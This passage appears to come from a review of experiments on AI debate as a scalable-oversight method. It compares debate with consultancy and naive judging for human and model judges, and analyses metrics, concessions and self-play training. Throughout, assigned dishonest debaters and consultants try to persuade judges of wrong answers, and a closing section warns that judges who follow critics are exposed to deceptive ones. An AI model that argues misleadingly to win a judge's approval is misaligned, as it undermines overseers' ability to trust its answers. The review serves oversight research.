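Even that comparison favours debate somewhat. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and, on average, more careful. Subtracting judges' accuracy before a session cannot remove this advantage, because that accuracy doesn't measure how well they evaluate arguments.

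Debate also had two speeches per round against consultancy's one. Unless the consultants wrote twice as much, its judges had more to read.

The judges' probabilities were also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

Debate's lead was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the groups (p = 0.13), so we cannot yet conclude that debate helps one group more than the other.

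The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change. This time the consultants chose which answer to defend, and they chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Debate's lead was only 3.8 points. The topic changed along with the baseline, so the fairer baseline may not account for all of the 6-point drop.

The COVID-19 results show how misleading that conclusion could be. Combining the study's figures, judges believed about 84% of the correct consultants and rejected about 37% of the incorrect ones. If 92.5% of those consultants had been correct, and judges had believed and rejected them at the same rates, accuracy would have been

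0.925 × 84% + 0.075 × 37% ≈ 80%.

Consultancy would then have beaten debate by 10 points. But debate beat consultancy by 3.8 points on climate claims, so the judges, claims or arguments must also have differed in other ways. The change of baseline could have reduced debate's advantage by much more than 6 points, with the change of topic offsetting part of that reduction.

The topic could matter in several ways. People may know more or hold firmer opinions about climate change than about COVID-19. The mix of true and false claims may also differ. In the set of climate claims assembled for tests with model judges, 146 were true and 37 were false, so always answering "true" would be right 80% of the time. If people judged a similar mix, both protocols had less room to improve on people's initial verdicts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test consultants who choose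 their answers on the COVID-19 claims, or consultants with assigned answers on the climate claims.

### One adviser who is usually right

Like the climate consultants, most real AI systems usually give the answer they consider right. The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* examined how people use such an adviser. The model was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), so few participants could answer them unaided.

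In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the model. Half of them also read a short argument for each answer before the conversation, which resembles a debate with one round and no rebuttals.

The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the rest reached 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy in the planned test.

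The arguments made people more sceptical of the model's answer. The conversation raised the log-odds that people gave to that answer by 1.60 on average without the arguments, and by 1.07 with them. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. But their Brier scores were worse overall, because the model was usually right and people who trusted it more therefore scored better.

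The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than they would have by always agreeing with the model. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

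Neither experiment included a full debate, so a debater who answered the model's case directly might have helped more. The results still indicate how much the benefit of hearing the other side depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If an opposing argument raised accuracy by 20 points when the adviser was wrong and changed nothing when the adviser was right, it would add 10 points in assigned consultancy, 5 points with the adviser in these experiments, and 1.5 points with an adviser who is right 92.5% of the time.

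## Model judges who see the whole problem

When judges can see the whole problem and try to solve it alone, comparing debate with naive judging matters more than comparing it with assigned consultancy. A consultant who argues well for a wrong answer can talk the judge out of a right one, so debate could beat assigned consultancy just by misleading the judge less.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets and about 5 million language model calls. Three of the datasets provided hidden-text tasks: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

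In the other six datasets, the judge saw everything the experts saw. Five were text-only: GPQA without the explanations, MMLU (school and college exam questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and PrOntoQA. A PrOntoQA puzzle contains statements such as "Fae is a cat", and the judge has to choose between a valid chain of reasoning and a copy with "is" and "is not" swapped. The sixth, MMMU, contains college-level questions about images.

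Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates had three rounds, and each speech was chosen from four candidates. Most runs used both answer orders and the rest randomised the order, so a preference for the answer listed first or second cannot have produced the gains.

On tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate beat both assigned consultancy and naive judging, except that Gemma 7B did no better with debate than on its own. Every judge did best when it could read the text itself. On text-only tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, debate again beat assigned consultancy, but whether it beat naive judging depended on the judge.

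| Judge | Debate compared with naive judging, visible problems |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. Even the one positive result is fragile, because with four judges tested, a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

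Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were most accurate when judging without experts (naive judging), less accurate with debate, and least accurate with consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore shows only that debate misled these judges less.

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions. Debate and naive judging did not differ significantly on these questions (p = 0.11). The paper's main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than debate on them, but an appendix reports that the difference was not significant.

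The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its case, and only two came from obviously poor arguments by the honest debater. In the human debates on hidden texts, by contrast, the most common problem was that the honest debater had failed to use the best evidence. When the judge can see the whole problem, its own reasoning seems to limit accuracy more than the quality of the honest debater's arguments does.

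Asking judges to reason step by step did not help and often lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge who works through the problem pays less attention to better reasoning from the experts. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions far more than to judge debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage against naive judging. If so, training the judges might reveal a gain that these experiments did not show.

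### Does the longer transcript explain the lead?

Debate's lead over consultancy in these experiments could come from its longer transcripts, which held up to 900 words of expert argument, compared with up to 450 in consultancy. The researchers did not compare the two at equal word counts, but when they cut both protocols to a single round, neither became significantly less accurate.

A one-round debate has at most 300 words. If it is about as accurate as a three-round debate, it would be more accurate than a three-round consultancy even though the judge would have a third less to read. In consultancy, tripling the consultant's allowance from 150 to 450 words made no clear difference to accuracy, so doubling it again to 900 probably wouldn't either.

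This is an inference, since a non-significant change does not rule out a difference of a few points. The models were only told to keep to the word limit, whereas Khan and colleagues rejected speeches that were too long. But length is unlikely to explain a lead that appeared on both kinds of task.

### More null results

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on problems the judge could see in full. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, debate was less accurate than a single GPT-4 answering directly. The single model had a small advantage because its score was the best of four ways of prompting it. It was also right more than 70% of the time without examples or debate, which left limited room for improvement.

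Khan's team then tried harder questions and a weaker judge. On GPQA, where GPT-4 was right less than 40% of the time, the debaters seemed to them to know too little to build a persuasive argument. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, debate did not improve on Claude 2's own answers on tasks such as MMLU. The team attributed this to the judge's limited ability to weigh arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

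Another team repeated the comparison on 100 GSM8K problems, each with a generated wrong answer and a proof of it. They used four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and seven debaters. One-round debate did not consistently beat naive judging and was only slightly better than consultancy. With 100 problems, the standard error of each accuracy score is 4 or 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain with any one judge.

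The replication also found no link between how persuasive the debaters were and how accurate the judge was. Kenton and colleagues got a similar result when they compared five debaters of different strengths. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the text was hidden from the judge, but both debater ratings and judge accuracy varied much less when the judge could see the problem. A judge who can see the problem depends less on the debaters, so a better debater changes fewer verdicts. There is therefore little evidence that persuasive debaters make judges more accurate except when the text is hidden.

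### Debaters who concede

Concessions are more of an issue when the judge can see the whole problem, because models trained to be honest struggle to argue persuasively for answers such as a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Khan and colleagues changed the instructions to debaters but could not prevent concessions on datasets such as MMLU. This is one reason they recommend QuALITY, where a long story usually contains some quotation to support either answer.

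Concessions can inflate accuracy. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of debates without a concession, and the debater with the wrong answer concedes in 10% of all debates. If the judge gets every conceded debate right, overall accuracy is 10% + 0.9 × 70% = 73%.

Concessions also raise accuracy in assigned consultancy, but only when the consultant has the wrong answer. A judge who believes 90% of correct consultants and disbelieves 50% of incorrect ones also scores 70%. If 10% of the incorrect consultants concede, the judge disbelieves 55% of them and the score rises to 72.5%. Naive judging has no experts who could concede, so its score stays the same. In this example, concessions add half a point to debate's lead over consultancy and 3 points to its lead over naive judging.

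None of the five controls would detect a debater's concession. The judge sees the concession in either order, gives the same verdict both times and is rightly confident in that verdict. The speech can be a normal length, and a better consultant would not change the debates. The experimenter has to read the transcripts and count the concessions, or use debaters without the honesty training. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their models' training may have handicapped the dishonest side, and they propose repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

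The null results on MMLU and similar datasets are harder to explain away because concessions should have raised debate's accuracy, yet debate still did not beat a model answering alone.

### Experts who choose their own answers

Concessions are much less of a problem if experts defend answers they have chosen. Elasky and Nakasako tested this arrangement in February 2026 on a partly repaired version of BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks whose solutions are checked by automatic tests. They also tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

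In half of the conditions, two experts each wrote a solution and debated them. In the other half, one expert wrote a solution and discussed it with a critic. The judge could accept or reject each solution, so two debaters could both be right or both be wrong. Each format had a matching consultancy in which the experts did not interact. The researchers ran everything with and without selecting the best of four speeches, which made 16 conditions in all.

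Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 conditions, level with it in four and more accurate in one. The exception was ARC-AGI with one solution, GPT-5 models and speech selection, where debate reached 80.1% accuracy and consultancy 75.0%. Without selection, debate reached 72.6% and consultancy 78.0%. Selection therefore helped debate and hurt consultancy, as it did on hidden texts, but this pattern did not hold for the programming tasks.

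The researchers also removed the speeches and showed the judge only the proposed solutions. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well as with the full transcripts. The arguments added no measurable benefit, so any help the judge got came from seeing a stronger model's answer.

Debate failed most strikingly when two GPT-5-mini experts argued over programming tasks. The judge accepted 30% of the incorrect solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident experts answering each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right. Compared with showing the solutions alone, debate changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. If all the other changes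 were improvements, debate lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

The same researchers, with Goyal, later attributed much of this to faulty tests. In one task, the instructions asked for a date series that includes both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote solutions with ten dates, and the judge's reasonable decision to accept them counted as a mistake because they failed the test. Elasky and colleagues found problems in 57% of the 1,140 original BigCodeBench tasks, though the February study had already repaired some of them.

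Faulty tests can't easily explain the whole effect. They also affected the judge who saw no speeches, yet that judge accepted only 30% of the supposedly incorrect solutions. The tests could explain the jump to 90% only if debate convinced the judge that many of those solutions were correct. ARC-AGI also has no such tests, because a grid either matches the target or doesn't. Eight of the 16 conditions used ARC-AGI, and debate avoided a loss in only five conditions overall, so it must have lost in at least three of the ARC-AGI conditions.

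### One proposer and one critic

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues obtained better results with stronger models and a single format. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

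The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. Some judges were much weaker than the experts. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

One of the programming problems asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct lower bound, the judge made up a small test case, traced the program on it and found the mistake.

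Debate produced better verdicts than open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, with no significant difference for the other two. The study's main measure was macro-F1. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from its published error counts.

| Experts and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate | Balanced accuracy, consultancy | Balanced accuracy, debate | Gain in macro-F1 |
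|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% | 22% | 75% | 89% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% | 47% | 63% | 76% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% | 33% | 67% | 81% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% | 42% | 76% | 77% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% | 43% | 73% | 73% | −0.2 points |

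For the three successful pairs, the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers and rejected barely more correct answers than before. This is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer during training rewards the model for giving it.

Order swapping and consistency filtering don't apply here, because the judge evaluates one solution instead of choosing between two. Length does not explain the gain. The judge did about as well after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening assessment as it did after a full debate, and much better than after a full consultancy. This shorter format also used fewer tokens in total than consultancy for all three successful pairs. Consultancy still did worse than debate on the programming tasks when it was given a second expert with its own solution.

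### What macro-F1 measures

The F1 score for correct answers combines two quantities: how many of the correct answers the judge accepts, and how many of the answers it accepts are correct. If the judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects FN correct ones, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 score for wrong answers is the same calculation with acceptance and rejection exchanged. Macro-F1 is the mean of the two.

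Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the proposers were right more often than not, so a judge could score above 50% on accuracy by accepting every answer. If 60.8% of answers are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%.

A debate researcher objected in an online discussion that macro-F1 is itself biased towards judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so debate could score higher without helping them tell right from wrong. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. One judge accepts 95 of the correct answers and 65 of the incorrect ones, and another accepts 65 and 35. Both are right 65% of the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 61.5% and the second 65%. The effect is larger for judges who guess. A judge who accepts half of the answers at random has a macro-F1 of 50%, and one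 who accepts 90% at random has a macro-F1 of about 40%.

The objection is correct about the measure, but the effect it describes accounts for little of this gain. In the Qwen3.5-122B programming experiment, the judge accepted 86% of the solutions after consultancy and 79% after debate. In reply to the objection, the researchers calculated that judges who accepted solutions at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 48.7% and 49.8%. That is a difference of about 1 point, while the observed difference was 14. The researchers also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one and is zero for any judge who guesses at random. The three successful pairs still improved significantly.

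The published error table supports this defence, although the paper's wording makes the improvement look smaller than it was. According to the paper, debate lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, but the percentages in the table are shares of all verdicts, including those on correct answers. If they were shares of the verdicts on wrong answers, and the judges rejected no more correct answers than before, balanced accuracy would rise by only 3.7 to 5 points.

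For the Gemini pair, 37.5% of the proposed answers were wrong. Accepted wrong answers made up 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy and 8.3% in debate, so the judge accepted 49% of the wrong answers in consultancy (18.3 / 37.5) and 22% in debate (8.3 / 37.5). It accepted almost every correct answer in both. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 14 points higher in debate than in consultancy. The gains for the other two successful pairs were 13 and 14 points, close to the values in the researchers' reply.

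Some of this gain still comes from correcting the judge's lean towards acceptance. If that lean adds a constant to the judge's log-odds, removing it from both protocols would raise balanced accuracy for the Qwen3.5-122B pair from 67% to about 78% in consultancy and from 81% to about 87% in debate. Debate's lead would fall from 14 points to about 8. This estimate depends on a simple assumption, but it suggests that debate both reduced this judge's lean and helped it tell right answers from wrong ones.

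### The judge's instructions and ability

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pair depends on the judge. They originally instructed the judge to trace the program on an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only if it could name a failing input, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They then reran the judging on the same transcripts with simpler instructions, and with the 122B model as judge.

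| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 points |

Debate scores barely change, while consultancy scores rise by up to 13 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that suited consultancy badly, and the researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. With the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the remaining gain is not statistically significant. But that judge is no weaker than the debaters, so the last two rows provide less evidence about supervising a model stronger than the judge.

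The researchers think the sceptical instructions led the smaller judge to overrule correct proposers, but this can't be the full explanation. In consultancy, the judge wrongly rejected a correct program in only 3.5% of its verdicts and wrongly accepted an incorrect one in 16%. Removing every wrongful rejection would have raised macro-F1 from about 70% to 73%, but the simpler instructions raised it to 77%, so they must also have reduced wrongful acceptances, possibly by no longer telling the judge to lean towards "correct".

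The simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form. Debate had no significant advantage for that judge with either set of instructions.

A weak consultancy baseline also affects the comparison in mathematics, which the researchers added in June 2026. Debate significantly beat open consultancy for two of three pairs, with gains in balanced accuracy of about 6 points. But the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 75.0% when it saw only the proposed solution, 74.6% after debate and 68.2% after consultancy. This judge did better with debate than with consultancy only because the consultant's speeches lowered its score. For the three pairs that improved on puzzles and code, debate also clearly beat showing the judge the solution alone.

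### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must recognise wrong answers better than the judge does when shown only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

For the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error. The judges also seemed to check less when a critic took part. Claude Opus reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. For the successful pairs, the rate was at least 78% in every format.

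In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the first condition is reasonable, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. The second condition is harder to assess because the same two pairs failed both conditions. A critic that is no better than the judge has little to offer even a judge that checks everything, so failing the first condition could by itself explain both null results. A single model wrote the reviews of the judges' behaviour, and no person had checked a sample of them.

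Other results suggest that the successful judges may not have contributed much. Adopting the critic's verdict would give a balanced accuracy of 88% for the Gemini pair, 73% for Opus and 84% for Qwen, compared with 89%, 76% and 81% for the judge after a debate. For Qwen, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this fall is probably because the questions that mislead critics are harder. Still, the researchers came to think that the judge was mostly approving the critic's conclusions.

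This matters because the critic had no incentive to mislead. Its instructions described a collaborative review in which both sides could win, and it could agree with the proposer. The same forum commenter argued that such a system is closer to an elaborate grader than adversarial debate, and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers replied that they intend to train models in both kinds of game. Until then, their gains show that a weak judge can benefit from a strong critic that is trying to be right. A judge that mostly follows the critic would have little protection against a deceptive one.

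The speeches after the critic's opening assessment did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. For the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the problems. The later speeches led the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but its verdicts became no more accurate overall.

Replies may still be useful. The critic reads the proposed solution before it writes, so its opening assessment is already a reply. In the one-round debates of Kenton and colleagues, neither debater has seen the other's argument, yet extra rounds brought no clear benefit there either. The original case for debate relies on long exchanges that narrow a dispute to something simple, and none of these experiments found an advantage from such exchanges. However, the debaters were following instructions and had not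 been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues suggest that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds to attack what their opponent said earlier.

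## Comparisons with stronger forms of consultancy

Many of the gains described so far are measured against assigned consultancy, in which the expert has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline shows little more than that a judge does better hearing both sides than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. A developer with a knowledgeable model would not normally assign it an answer to defend at random. Letting the model give its own answer is simpler and usually gives better answers, so debate should beat that as well.

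One reply from debate researchers is that assigned consultancy represents a worst case of RLHF. Current models usually choose the right answer, but a future model might know more than its supervisors and have reasons to mislead them.

The second reply, from a researcher who worked on the consultancy experiments, was made in an online discussion and is about measurement. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without supervising anything. Assigning the model the correct answer only half the time removes this shortcut and makes it easier to see how much a judge learns from the speeches. The researcher would not want to use assigned consultancy to answer real questions.

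Both replies are reasonable, but they only justify using assigned consultancy to measure what judges learn from a single advocate, not treating it as the best alternative to debate. Assigned consultancy may not even be better than no help. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, accuracy with a single expert was 51.25% before the session and 48.75% after it.

### Letting the expert choose

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a stronger baseline. During training, the expert picks an answer and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. Assigned consultancy trains the expert the same way, except that a coin flip picks the answer. After training, the developer accepts the open consultant's answer, whereas in assigned consultancy the judge still has to decide.

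Roger argues that the reward makes it safe to let an untrusted model choose which answer to defend, as long as the truth is easier to defend. If the expert can make the correct answer more convincing than the incorrect one, it earns the most by picking the correct answer, whatever its other goals. If the incorrect answer is more convincing, the expert can earn more by picking that, while assigned consultancy might still be right half of the time. But a developer who knew this about a question could flip a coin instead of using the expert.

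Open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend, can beat debate when the judge is noisy. Suppose that justifications for the correct answer are on average 0.1 log-odds more convincing, and that the judge's reaction to each justification varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In a debate, a judge who compares one justification for each answer will pick the correct answer only 53% of the time. In open consultancy, an expert that cannot predict the noise has the best chance of persuading the judge if it defends the answer whose justifications are more convincing on average, so it always chooses the correct answer.

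Another debate researcher objected that this treats an argument as equally convincing in both protocols. A capable expert could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one may accept either, and needs an opponent to show which one contains the mistake. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, but considered it an open question when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

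A model trained on debate could also choose the answer it expects to win with, which would give it the same protection against a noisy judge. A fair comparison with open consultancy would therefore let debaters choose their answers too, as Roger accepted. He gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

### How often the expert is right

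Kenton and colleagues tested an untrained version of open consultancy without running new sessions, because they already had two consultancies for every question, one for each answer. They asked the consultant model the question directly, letting it read the source text on hidden-text tasks, and kept the consultancy that defended the answer it gave. For open debate, they used the existing debates and marked the debater defending that answer as the protagonist.

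The model chose the correct answer to 88% of questions in the hidden-text tasks, 84% in the visible text-only tasks and 71% in the image task. On hidden texts, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. (The first version of the paper showed lower scores for open consultancy with weak judges, because a coding error had used the judge's model to choose the consultant's answers.) Debate's lead over consultancy in overall accuracy therefore disappeared or reversed once the consultant defended its own answer, though this was measured only for experts without training in either protocol.

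In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the consultant chose the right answer but very inaccurate when it chose the wrong one. In open debate, they were much more accurate when the protagonist chose the wrong answer, though somewhat less accurate when it chose the right one.

Which protocol has the higher overall accuracy depends on how often the expert is right. Suppose a judge of consultancies gives the correct verdict 95% of the time when the expert is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong, while the rates for debate are 88% and 45%. If the expert is right with probability q, the two protocols are equally accurate when

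0.95q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.88q + 0.45(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.81.

| Expert is right (invented example) | Always agreeing | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 66.5% |
| 71% | 71% | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| 81% | 81% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 84% | 84% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| 88% | 88% | 85.4% | 82.8% |

A judge who always agrees with the expert is exactly as accurate as the expert. Scrutiny improves on this only if the judge rejects more wrong answers than right ones. With these numbers, consultancy beats blind agreement only when the expert is right less than 75% of the time, and debate does so only when the expert is right less than 79% of the time.

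But blind agreement is useless for training, because it rewards wrong answers as much as right ones. In the example, the judge of consultancies accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, a difference of 10 points. The judge of debates accepts 88% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, a difference of 33 points. These differences don't depend on how often the expert is right. So debate can give a better training signal even when its overall accuracy is lower.

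The filtered data also show that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the model had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model tends to choose wrongly on harder questions. Assigned consultancy may therefore overstate how well judges would catch a model's real mistakes.

Debate's lead was smaller or less consistent in the studies described earlier where experts actually chose their answers. Debate led by 3.8 points when people judged climate claims, and it produced gains for three of five pairs of models in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues.

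### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on how often the expert is right. They ask how much better an expert does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood on the same question. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the expert has argued for it, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the expert has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

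log p₁ − log p₂.

If the judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the natural logs of these probabilities differ by about 0.29, so telling the truth earns a slightly higher reward.

A protocol in which the expert picks any answer and the judge always believes it would be more than 90% accurate on a sample of school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer on more than 90% of them. Its score difference would be zero, because the judge would give a probability of 1 to any answer the expert argued for. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the score difference becomes the judge's log-odds for the correct answer. Using the score difference therefore changes the assessment of consultancy much more than that of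 debate.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three stronger models as experts, two of which were also tested with a calculator. They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, so the measure has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Naive judging | 1.24 |
| One speech, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
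| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The small gap between debate and naive judging is more informative about debate than the huge gap between debate and consultancy. On this scale, a score of 1.24 means that the unaided judge gave the correct answer an average probability of 81%. After the simultaneous debates, that average was about 85%. A gain of 4 or 5 percentage points on 100 problems is promising but could be partly luck.

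Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate, because an expert who gave one speech without questions did far better. However, they also told the consultant that its arguments did not have to be correct and that its sole goal was to convince the judge, while they gave the single-speech expert the same instructions as a debater.

An average can also hide questions on which lying is the better strategy. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should examine the worst cases, because a single undetected falsehood from a very capable system could do serious harm.

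### Two consultants instead of one

Ensembled consultancy is another way to strengthen consultancy. The judge hears a consultant for each answer, scores the two consultancies separately, and picks the answer with the higher score. Suppose the judge gives the correct consultant a confidence of 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.7. In assigned consultancy, the judge would believe either consultant, so it would be right half of the time. In ensembled consultancy, it would pick the correct answer. Sudhir and colleagues' measure is positive on exactly the questions that ensembled consultancy gets right.

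Comparing the scores doesn't help, however, when the incorrect consultant is the more convincing one.

In double consultancy, the judge reads the speeches of both consultants together and gives one verdict. The consultants never see each other's speeches, so the judge gets a case for each answer but no replies. Any further gain in accuracy from having the same experts debate would have to come from their responses to each other, so comparing the two formats can isolate the value of rebuttal, which the theoretical case for debate depends on.

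### Training against a judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael introduced both baselines in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges answered QuALITY questions without seeing the text. Debates had two turns, with both debaters speaking simultaneously in each, and the order of the debaters was random.

The judge was the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name, and these probabilities were well calibrated. This makes the study the closest so far to a test of debate with a calibrated judge and fair consultancy baselines.

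The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. The researchers first trained it to imitate earlier debate transcripts and then to win debates against itself. In each training debate, one debater wrote two versions of its first speech and then two versions of its second speech for each first speech, which made four complete debates. Each second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, and each first speech's score was the average over the two debates that contained it.

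These scores fed into a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely. The standard method records only which text is better. Here the strength of the preference for one speech over another was

σ(7(C₁ − C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the judge's confidences after the two speeches. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a preference of 80%, and equal confidences give 50%. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so nothing rewarded the debaters directly for making the judge more accurate. The researchers trained a separate model in a similar way to win as a single consultant, and used it for all three forms of consultancy.

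Training made both the debater and the consultant more persuasive. The debater's win rate against debaters from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge went from believing the consultant 36% of the time to about half the time. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debater was trained, but did not rise as the consultant was trained.

The published p-value for the increase is below one in a million, which seems too low for a test of 433 questions. An increase of four percentage points is about 17 questions. Even if 17 verdicts had improved and none had got worse, the p-value would be about 0.00002. The analysis presumably pooled many verdicts on the same questions, which are not independent. The increase may well be real, but its size is less certain than a reader might infer from the p-value.

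*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, describes debate as the only protocol tested in which stronger experts significantly improved the judge's accuracy. When the researchers repeated the training with only one turn, accuracy also rose with the consultant's skill, but the trend was too noisy to be significant. A significant trend for debate and a non-significant one for consultancy don't by themselves show that the trends differ.

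### The gap to each baseline

The researchers also compared the protocols by average accuracy across all stages of training. They divided the questions by whether the debater model would have chosen the correct answer before it was trained to win.

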